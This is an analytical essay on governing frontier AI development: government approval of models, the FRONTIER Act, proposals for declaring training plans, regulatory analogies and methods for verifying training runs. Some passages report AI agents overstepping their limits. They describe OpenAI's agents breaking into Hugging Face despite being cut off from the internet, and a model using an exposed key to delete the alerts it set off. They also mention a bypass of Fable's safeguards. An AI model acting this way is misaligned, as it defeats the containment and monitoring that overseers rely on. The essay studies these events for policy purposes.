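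Nobody outside the process can tell how the framework deals with these problems. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration had completed it by 3 August and arranged to discuss it with companies the next day, but the official who confirmed this gave no details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not even know which models it covered.

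### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic turned both off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the move unprecedented.

The two models had been available for three days when the US government ordered access suspended. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, took effect at once and did not explain the security concern in detail. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off all users. Before the launch, the company, the US government and others had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat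 Fable's safeguards. Giving the government early access had therefore not settled whether it would accept the model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the reported bypass led Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Every other model that Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also rejected harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and four days later it lifted the controls altogether.

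That account comes from Anthropic, whose product the government had stopped, and the government hasn't published a full account. The Next Web mentions reports, based on anonymous sources, that officials feared a China-linked group would use the bypass to reach Mythos. If officials had such intelligence, the order is easier to understand, because Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would not have addressed their concern.

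### Whether this is licensing in practice

OpenAI's next launch followed a similar course. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and after sharing their names with officials. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. A company will find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request after watching the government shut down a rival's product.

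The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reached much the same conclusion. It complains in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company has to do to get a licence. On 3 August five senators asked for the standards behind such restrictions and the legal authority for them, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

The order's wording and OpenAI's consent are evidence against this view, and two cases are too few to show a settled system. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have blocked any attempt. But this protects a company only if it goes to court, and negotiating with officials may get its product back sooner.

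The arrangement looks like approval before release, at least for models with strong cyber capabilities. But it lacks the main advantage approval can offer a developer, which is knowing beforehand what it must prove. The government keeps its standard secret, so Fenwick could not write a safety case for Teasel to meet it. The Center for American Progress adds that secrecy makes favouritism easy, because a president could delay one company's model and clear a competitor's. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with disclosure and court review.

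### The FRONTIER Act

The bill, which Congress has not passed, would create much of that system. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for a committee to take up the bill in September and to add rules on containing AI models.

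Its duties grow with the size of the company. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives three tiers:

- A **frontier developer** has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or started to. It must publish a report on each new model by the time of release and report serious incidents.
- A **large frontier developer** has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million. It must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit.
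- A **very large frontier developer** has spent at least $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion in the same period. It must also hire a licensed verifier.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Fenwick belongs in the middle tier if it spends $2 billion a year on AI. It would need a current disclosure statement on file before it could develop Teasel, or face a fine of $10,000 a day. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so an overseer would learn from it who was training a frontier model but not when, where or how the training run would happen.

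The bill relies mainly on later checks. The auditor would check whether Fenwick had followed its framework, and would have access to its records, systems and staff. The audit report must describe any material deviation and the reasons for it. If Fenwick's framework required tests before internal use, an auditor who found the July team would have to report it. Fenwick could not make the auditor's fee depend on the result, and would have to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. Like California's law, the bill requires summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every quarter. It drops California's condition that a loss of control counts as an incident only if it hurts someone, and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

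An auditor can find that Fenwick faithfully followed a poor framework. The bill deals with this partly through minimum federal requirements for frameworks, which a new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write. For the largest companies, the verifier must also judge whether the precautions are good enough, and report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. Precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the verifier would have to estimate both, and both are very uncertain.

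The verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to fall short of this standard. It would keep the licence if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy but the company had not acted. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, although they may protect themselves by listing every weakness they can think of.

If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

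The bill would bar the use of any other federal power to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. If the bill had been law in June, the Commerce Department would have had to give its reasons for suspending Fable 5 on those grounds and set conditions for lifting the order. The department might still have used export controls by citing another threat to national security.

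The fines are also much higher than California's, because each day of a continuing violation counts separately. If Fenwick saved $50 million by skipping a required evaluation for a year, the expected fine, at the maximum rate, would exceed the saving if the chance of detection were above about 14%. In return for these stronger duties, the bill would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. It targets laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois, though states could still enforce the federal rules in court.

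### Proposals from developers and advocates

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, OpenAI's in June 2026. According to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both want a fixed process for government review of new models because they dislike the administration's case-by-case decisions. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Companies benefit from predictable rules, so their support for a review process doesn't show how demanding a process they would accept.

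*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover any developer that trains a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would make developers publish frameworks that meet federal minimum standards, but it would give the government a larger role in checking them. Government examiners would do all the checking at first, much as the Federal Reserve keeps permanent teams on the largest banks. Private verifiers could take over part of it once there were enough qualified ones, but the government would always decide whether a framework was adequate.

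ARI's reason is that no healthy market for verifiers exists yet. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this by not requiring companies to hire a verifier until a year after the government has licensed one with room for clients. But that could leave the largest companies without a verifier for a long time. Government examiners could start sooner if the government could hire them. It would have to compete for staff with the companies being examined, so ARI asks for special funding and pay.

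The proposal also comes closer to prior declaration for the use of AI to automate AI research. Developers would file confidential figures every quarter, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous research and the share of its results that people check. They would report any material change within four business days. Fenwick would probably have had to report the July team this way if its use of Teasel had greatly increased the amount of automated work. These filings describe what has already happened, so they give early warning about the next model but do not grant permission for any model.

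ARI's emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The proposal also contains a less conspicuous power to stop work. If the government and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to halt further development or release until they resolved the dispute. Depending on how a law defined a dispute, examiners could use this power much as a licensing agency uses its power to refuse a license. The proposal would let states set stricter rules and would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

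### Approval and freedom of speech

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which forbid speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. If publishing a model is speech, requiring developers to get approval first may be unconstitutional.

The best-known precedent is from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The government classed such software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Bernstein argued that this requirement prevented him from teaching and publishing his work. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recount that a district court ruled in his favour. The appeal court distinguished source code, which programmers read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The case ended without a binding precedent.

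Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, which are numbers that no reader could understand. It probably also protects text that people produce with a model, so a ban on offering access to the model could still restrict speech. On this view, requiring approval is easiest to defend before training, when there is nothing yet to publish, and hardest to defend when a researcher wants to release code or a scientific paper.

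Their main reply to the objection is that the Constitution allows some prior restraints if the procedure is fair. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly to defend a refusal, and bear the burden of proof there. ARI's 72-hour order follows this pattern closely. The FRONTIER Act also puts the burden of proof on the government, but leaves it to the company to ask for a hearing. The June directive gave Anthropic no detailed reasons and, as far as the company's account shows, no date by which a court or official would review it.

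Classifying AI research would face a much stricter legal test. The government would have to prove that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher therefore expect model approval to survive in court more easily than classification. They favour both policies, and they acknowledge that the law on software and speech is unsettled.

They see administrative law as the larger obstacle to approval. An agency would need clear authority from Congress, and making rules takes time. Under the FRONTIER Act, the first rules would be due 180 days after enactment and the first audits after a year. Fenwick planned to take Teasel from the start of training to release in about six months.

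## When development departs from the declared plan

By October, Fenwick had departed from its February declaration several times. For example, its engineers replaced data in week six, and a team started using an early version of Teasel in July. Developers can depart from a plan in these ways without acting in bad faith, so a regime built on declarations needs a rule for what happens when the work no longer matches the plan.

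### Why training rarely follows the plan

Some of the most detailed public accounts of training are several years old. When Meta trained the language model OPT-175B on 992 chips in the winter of 2021–22, it published its engineers' logbook. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) reported in *OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models* that in about two months the team restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines. Several times the model's errors suddenly grew, and the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights. They also tried a different training algorithm partway through, saw progress stall and switched back.

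Google had similar trouble with its PaLM model. In *PaLM: Scaling Language Modeling with Pathways*, Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues (2022) described about 20 sudden jumps in the error rate, at irregular intervals. Each time, the engineers went back about 100 steps and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. The skipped batches caused no trouble when the team tried them from a different checkpoint, so the team could not have prevented the jumps by removing bad data beforehand.

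Engineers have since become better at preventing this. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint while training its V3 model in 2024. But hardware still fails. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. At the same rate per chip, Fenwick's 100,000 chips would cause about 47 interruptions a day.

Developers also change their plans because they learn something. During Llama 3's pretraining, Meta added more mathematics, non-English text and recent web pages, and reduced the share of data it had found to be poor. Post-training took six rounds, each using new examples collected with the latest models, so nobody could have specified the sixth round before seeing the fifth. OpenAI's safety report on *GPT-5.3-Codex*, a coding model released in February 2026, mentions a test built from 20 real research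 and engineering problems inside the company. Each had delayed a major project by at least a day, and some had influenced the outcome of large training runs.

The same report shows how a forecast based on one kind of test can miss an important improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor on one set of professional hacking puzzles and only slightly better at attacking web applications, but it succeeded in 80% of the simulated network attacks, against 53% for the predecessor. In one of those attacks, it found a key that the testers had left exposed in a log and used it to delete the alerts it had set off.

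### Plans for experiments that no person chose

Declaring a plan traditionally presupposes that somebody has decided what to do, but this is less certain with AI agents. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests programs, had found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train the company's Gemini models, which shortened their training by 1%. People had set the goal but had not thought of the change.

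Suppose Fenwick's agents run 2,000 small experiments a week and choose each one in light of the last. Fenwick can't list the experiments in February, but it can declare the limits within which the agents work: how much compute they may use, which data and networks they can reach, and what they are trying to improve. It can also declare who decides whether a result goes into the main training run. If 20 results a week reach that point, people can examine every one. Writing down reasons for all 2,000 experiments, at ten minutes each, would take 333 hours a week, and Fenwick would soon have another agent do it.

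A plan for automated research mostly sets limits, so the research departs from the plan when it crosses a limit, not when it runs an unlisted experiment. This works only if the limits hold in practice. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face when they were supposed to have no access to the public internet. Such a plan also does little about many small changes that each stay within the limits but together produce something nobody assessed.

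### Three rules for changes

Regulators of other technologies have had to decide which changes to an approved plan need fresh approval. Their answers fall into three groups.

The simplest rule is that every change needs approval, and the law on high-risk medical devices comes fairly close to it. When a change to an approved pacemaker affects its safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer must apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for an additional approval, called a supplement. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014), in *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices via Original and Supplement Premarket Approval Pathways*, counted 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements for heart devices between 1979 and 2012. The median device had 50 supplements. Many supplements concerned manufacturing, but 37% changed the design.

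An overseer that has to approve so many changes can't examine each one as thoroughly as the original. Among the more significant supplements that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2012, only 23% included new data from human trials. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, reached the market through a supplement in 2004 without a human trial. By the time the company withdrew it in 2007 because the wires were prone to fracture, doctors had implanted about 268,000. A rule that looks strict may therefore lead to fairly light review. But most of these supplements caused no known disaster, and requiring a full trial for each would have kept many improvements from patients.

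**The developer screens its own changes.** Each American nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed when it licensed the plant. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59 (eCFR), lets the operator alter the plant, change its procedures or run new tests without NRC approval unless the change would affect the technical specifications in the licence or meet any one of eight criteria. Some criteria cover changes that would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident already in the report. Others cover changes that could cause a new type of accident, breach a design limit or replace the method of analysis. The operator must write down its reasons, keep them and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. NRC guidance (2001) lists a procedure for inspecting these evaluations.

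The word "minimal" was argued over for years. According to the NRC's (1999) announcement of the change, the older rule required approval for an "unreviewed safety question". Read literally, that covered any increase in risk, however small. An NRC (1999) staff paper reports that the commissioners then told their staff to allow minimal increases. The staff proposed that a change could increase the calculated consequences of an accident by up to 10% of the gap between the plant's current value and the regulatory limit. The NRC's own advisers replied that nobody had properly justified the 10% figure, and asked how the agency would manage a series of such changes.

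Suppose the limit is 100, a plant's calculated value is 50, and each change can use up a tenth of the remaining margin. The first change can raise the value by 5, the second by 4.5, and so on. After seven changes the value is 76, and more than half of the original margin has gone without a single application. The staff's proposal also included a fixed guideline value for each type of accident and applied whichever of the two limits was tighter, which stops the erosion at a known point.

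Screening also depends on the judgement of a company that would prefer not to need approval. The operator of California's San Onofre plant replaced its steam generators with redesigned ones and concluded under 50.59 that the redesign itself needed no licence amendment. In January 2012 a tube in one of the nearly new generators leaked. Inspectors found unexpected wear in many other tubes, and the plant never ran again. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had missed an opportunity to question the operator's reasoning.

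**Changes within agreed limits need no further approval.** Since 2022, American law has let the maker of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their risks. A company might plan to retrain its stroke-detection software on scans from new hospitals, and to release the new version only if it finds at least as many strokes as the old one on a fixed set of test scans. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. It generally needs a new application to make a change outside the plan or to release a version that fails the agreed test.

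This makes the company and the regulator debate changes at the start, when the regulator can still refuse them. It suits changes that the company can foresee. The law is too recent for anyone to know how often companies exceed their limits or whether regulators notice.

### Five changes to Teasel

Suppose that under the third rule, Fenwick had agreed to these limits in February. It could restart from any saved checkpoint, replace up to 5% of the data with material from declared sources, and exceed its planned compute by up to 10%. Only the test team could use Teasel before the tests were over. Fenwick would pause if the model completed three of ten simulated attacks.

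| Change | If every change needs approval | If Fenwick screens changes | If the February limits apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts after chips fail | Approval each time | Free; a log entry is enough | Free |
| New data in week six | Approval, while the chips sit idle or train on data that Fenwick knows is faulty | Probably free, with written reasons | Free if it replaces no more than 5% |
| A second round of post-training | Approval before the round begins | Open to argument, since more training may add dangerous skills | Free, because total compute rises by 9% |
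| A team uses an early version to write training code | Approval | Approval, because flawed or sabotaged code is a new type of accident | Approval |
| A new safety argument after four of ten attacks succeed | Approval | Approval, because the old analysis no longer holds | A pause, then approval |

The first row shows that universal approval is unworkable for training. If Fenwick restarted by hand 35 times, as Meta did with OPT-175B, and waited a day for permission each time, the idle chips would cost $168 million. An overseer would have to exempt restarts, and adding exemptions would move the policy toward one of the other rules.

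The second round of post-training is the hardest case. It stays within a 10% limit on operations but would have broken a 10% limit on spending, and neither limit measures whether the extra training made Teasel more dangerous. A sensible plan would let Fenwick run the second round but require it to repeat the cyberattack tests afterwards.

All three rules require the July team to get approval, but none of them helps if the team's manager doesn't see borrowing an early checkpoint as a change. The cyberattack result raises a different problem, because Fenwick discovered that its safety case was wrong rather than deciding to change something. The 2001 NRC guidance refers to separate instructions for plants found to be degraded or not to match their documents. A rule for AI would likewise have to cover both discoveries and decisions.

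Fenwick could have combined screening with agreed limits, setting limits for the changes it expected and screening all others, with an overseer reading a sample of its reasons. For routine engineering, this is clearly better than requiring approval for every change. It is less convincing for changes to a model's capabilities, because their effects are harder to predict. A nuclear engineer can calculate how a new valve would affect a known type of accident, but Fenwick would have to guess what another round of reinforcement learning would do.

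### Deepwater Horizon and the 737 MAX

Two disasters show how a change can get past the people meant to examine it, even in an industry with long-established approval procedures.

In April 2010 the oil company BP was preparing to leave its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico until another rig could come to produce the oil. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had to replace heavy drilling mud, whose weight helped hold back the oil and gas, with lighter seawater. BP asked the regulator, the Minerals Management Service, for permission to set a cement plug unusually deep, 3,300 feet below the seabed. According to the presidential commission that investigated the spill, the agency agreed in less than 90 minutes. With the plug that deep, the crew would remove much more mud before setting it.

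BP's engineers also revised the procedure repeatedly between 12 and 20 April. The company's supervisors on the rig first saw the final version on the morning of the 20th. That evening gas reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people. The commission found no evidence that the late changes had gone through any formal risk assessment. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the whole procedure was still safe. The official who had approved part of the plan in advance considered one request at a time, under time pressure, and relied on BP's explanation.

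Boeing's failure concerned a change to MCAS, a program it had added to the 737 MAX to push the aircraft's nose down in certain extreme manoeuvres. The first version could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed and when two different kinds of sensor showed that the aircraft was in such a manoeuvre. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The new version could also act on a single sensor and activate repeatedly.

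The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that flight test staff at the Federal Aviation Administration had known about the revision. But key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told investigators they hadn't known about it. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

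In this case somebody at the regulator knew about the change, but the people whose earlier conclusions relied on the old version didn't. Fenwick could easily cause the same problem. If it told only an overseer's compute specialist about the second round of post-training, the specialist might see an acceptable 9% overrun while a colleague assessing cyber risk kept relying on tests from before that round. A change notice is more useful if it lists the affected parts of the safety case.

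### Safety frameworks as declared plans

No AI company has yet had to file a full training plan like Fenwick's. The companies' safety frameworks are the closest thing to a public record. These cover many models rather than one run, so they show how companies treat a plan but not how accurately they can forecast training.

Companies have often revised their declared plans. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework and said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of disloyal insiders that one of its security standards had to protect against, about a week before it released the first model under that standard. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened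 or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

A company can revise its plan without breaching California's law if it publishes the revision and its reasons on time. Some revisions reflect better evidence, but the timing can be suspicious when a company relaxes a standard just before a model would have had to meet it.

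Reports have also been late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later, explaining that the release had been experimental. xAI launched Grok 4 that July and published a safety report the next month. Both companies had earlier made voluntary transparency commitments, and neither faced a penalty.

### The complaints against OpenAI

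GPT-5.3-Codex led to the first public accusation that a company had broken its own framework under SB 53. OpenAI classed the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework then required special safeguards against a misaligned model inside the company, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company said the safeguards were required only for a model that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this model lacked such autonomy.

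OpenAI conceded in the model's safety report that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in later versions. It also admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. The report's evidence is mixed. US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, but it solved none of the challenges in an outside firm's test of long, multi-stage attacks. Neither result could settle the dispute because OpenAI had never defined how much autonomy was too much.

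California's attorney general would not say whether his office was investigating the complaint, and the office has announced no finding. Even if OpenAI's reading was right, the case shows a weakness of declared plans, because the company told the public what its promise meant only when it released a model that the promise might cover.

The July attack on Hugging Face raised a more serious version of the same question. The Preparedness Framework also has a "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it specified adequate safeguards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) quoted several specialists who thought the models had reached that level. But one definition of the level requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and even Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, accepted that whether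 the models met it was debatable. OpenAI didn't answer the question directly at the time. In September it classed a later model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical.

By then OpenAI had a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which it designates as its framework under California's law. It defines three tiers of risk for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It also covers harmful manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and defines no tiers for it. The top cyber tier uses nearly the same words as the Critical level, but the document doesn't repeat the promise to halt development there. It states that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and that a model within acceptable levels may be approved for continued development.

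It also describes when OpenAI will revise its report on a model, such as when further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities, when new uses materially increase the risk, or after a serious incident. This screening-type change rule would cover Teasel's second round and probably the July team. But OpenAI limits the rule to models subject to the EU's AI Act and decides for itself what is material. OpenAI also need not update a report if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

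In September the Midas Project complained again, claiming that OpenAI had released two versions of GPT-5.6 and then GPT-6 Astra without assigning any of them to the promised tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which according to the Midas Project has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident of its compliance. This complaint is easier to check than the first, because a reader can look for the tiers in the published reports. It is less clear whether the law required OpenAI to publish the tiers or only to assess them.

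California has since acted, though mainly over Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It also states that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's front page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53.

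Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any resulting profits. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court has ruled on the state's allegations. The state's main case relies on older, broader laws that let it seek far more than the fines in SB 53.

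### Vague plans and empty plans

If companies are punished only for departing from their plans, they have a good reason to promise little. Suppose Fenwick makes 20 specific promises, each with an independent 5% chance of being broken. It then has a 64% chance of breaking at least one. A rival that makes only three such promises has a 14% chance, so it is less likely to be punished, although its plan is less informative and its model may be no safer.

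Existing frameworks are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Many of these documents predate SB 53, so fear of its fines can't be the main explanation. OpenAI's two frameworks fit the theory better, because OpenAI promises to halt development only in the voluntary one. But OpenAI wrote the other to meet legal minimums and says the voluntary one goes further, so the difference doesn't prove that the law weakened its commitments.

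Rules for revising a plan can also be too loose. If Fenwick can revise its declaration whenever the work changes, and decide for itself which revisions matter, it will never be in breach, and an overseer will learn little from the original. OpenAI came close to this in its response to the February complaint. Accused of departing from its plan, it said, in part, that it would rewrite the plan more clearly.

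Of the two, vagueness is probably easier to correct, because an overseer can see it before the work starts. The FDA can refuse a change control plan that is too general, and the manufacturer then has to apply for each significant change. A specific plan therefore gives the manufacturer more freedom later. California has no equivalent, since a company chooses its own rules and no one has to approve them. The FRONTIER Act would come closer. It would set federal minimum requirements for frameworks and, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan, official criteria for which changes to a model or a framework count as significant. Under a rule like the FDA's, Fenwick could still double its post-training in August without asking permission, but only if its February plan had said it might and had named the tests it would repeat afterwards.

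## Checking a declared run against what happened, and what each regime costs

An overseer who holds Fenwick's February declaration and its logs still has to establish that the recorded computation produced Teasel, and that Fenwick did not also train something it never recorded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds its analysis on the distinction between these two tasks. An auditor could rerun every step of Teasel's training, find no fault in it, and still not know whether Fenwick had trained a second model in the same building.

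### Rough checks on the total

In the easiest check, the overseer compares the hardware-based and design-based estimates of Teasel's compute with each other and with the electricity the data centre used. This requires no access to the computers. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten between such estimates as evidence of a breach. Smaller gaps are hard to interpret, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. For Teasel, a factor of two is 3.3 × 10^26 operations, enough to train a second model of the same size.

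These figures also come from Fenwick, so a consistent set of false ones would pass. If Fenwick rented its chips, the overseer could ask the cloud company for the usage records it already keeps for billing. Erben and colleagues note that this helps less when the developer and cloud company are closely linked. Another problem for the European Commission is that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues also suggest estimating a model's training compute from its performance. This requires no confidential data, but a developer with an unusually efficient training method would appear to have used more compute than it did.

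### Running part of the training again

An auditor can get stronger evidence by repeating some of the computation, which is called re-execution. Fenwick saves checkpoints as it trains and records the order in which it uses the data. The auditor loads one checkpoint, runs the next few steps and compares the result with the checkpoint Fenwick saved after those steps. The auditor can check any stretch of the run without repeating the earlier ones.

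*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed this for other purposes, to settle who had trained a disputed model and to check work that a company had sent to computers it didn't trust. They argued that forging a record by working backwards from the final model would take at least as much work as training. According to *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), later researchers found ways to forge one with less work.

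Proof-of-training-data, a method from 2023, relies instead on the model's memory of its training data. Models tend to fit the examples they saw most recently unusually well, so each checkpoint should bear traces of the data the developer says it had just used. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, object that such traces show which data a model saw but not whether the developer followed the declared procedure. When they manipulated training to change a language model's answers to chosen questions, 86% of the manipulations remained effective under a check of this kind.

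Su and colleagues use the same data to calculate gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight changes at a training step, from both the auditor's result and the developer's checkpoint. They then look at the full spread of differences rather than a single summary figure. None of the manipulations worked against this check. An older check, based on the distance between two sets of weights, also stopped them when the auditor compared every step, but stopped none when the checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart. The gradient check also caught every case of four simpler shortcuts, such as skipping a tenth of the data in a step.

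Re-execution, however, requires a developer to fix the data, their order and the random settings before training starts. Fenwick could not have done that in February, because it replaced some of its data in week six. Nguyen and colleagues propose a scheme that allows for such changes. A researcher experiments freely, posts a "blueprint" for one attempt just before training it, and posts another if the plan changes, while the old blueprint stays on record. Re-execution therefore needs only a fixed description of each stretch of training, which Fenwick could supply as it went along, and not an accurate forecast of the whole run.

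### Why honest reruns differ

Two training runs that start from different random weights end with different weights, even if they follow the same plan. An auditor who starts from a saved checkpoint avoids most of this variation, but some remains because chips round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding.

A chip that keeps only three significant digits can get different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4, depending on the order. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add enormous quantities of numbers, and different models of chip add them in different orders. The longer the rerun, the more these discrepancies can build up.

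Auditors therefore need a tolerance, which they set by experiment. Nguyen and colleagues repeated stretches of their own honest training and allowed ten times the largest error they found. For a small image model, this limit was sometimes very loose, and in one case a partly fabricated stretch passed. Su and colleagues measured the differences that arise honestly across ten types of chip and set their tolerance at three times those differences.

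Loosening the tolerance reduces false accusations against honest developers but lets more cheating go undetected. When Su and colleagues reused their limits under changed conditions, such as a new dataset, they wrongly rejected 0.055% of honest stretches on average and 1.1% at worst. An auditor who checked 300 stretches of an honest run would raise at least one false alarm about 15% of the time at the average rate and about 96% of the time at the worst. A single mismatch should therefore lead to a second check, ideally on the type of chip that Fenwick used, before anyone alleges a breach.

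Nobody has shown that these methods work for a frontier model. Nguyen and colleagues tested models with at most 500,000 weights, and Su and colleagues mostly retrained small parts of existing models. Teasel has 10^12 weights, and Fenwick trained it on 100,000 chips at once.

### How many segments to check

Suppose an auditor divides Teasel's pretraining into 100,000 segments, each about 100 seconds long, and picks some at random to rerun. If Fenwick falsified a share f of them and the auditor checks k, then

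detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Each pick misses the falsified segments with probability 1 − f, and the auditor fails only if all k picks miss. The formula assumes that a rerun always exposes a falsified segment.

| Falsified segments out of 100,000 | Chance that 300 random checks include at least one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.3% |

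Nguyen and colleagues compared the formula with experiments with ten checks per run. The formula predicts that at most 35% of runs will pass when a tenth of the work is fabricated. In the experiments, between 31% and 49% of such runs passed, depending on the type of model. When they fabricated half the work, no run passed.

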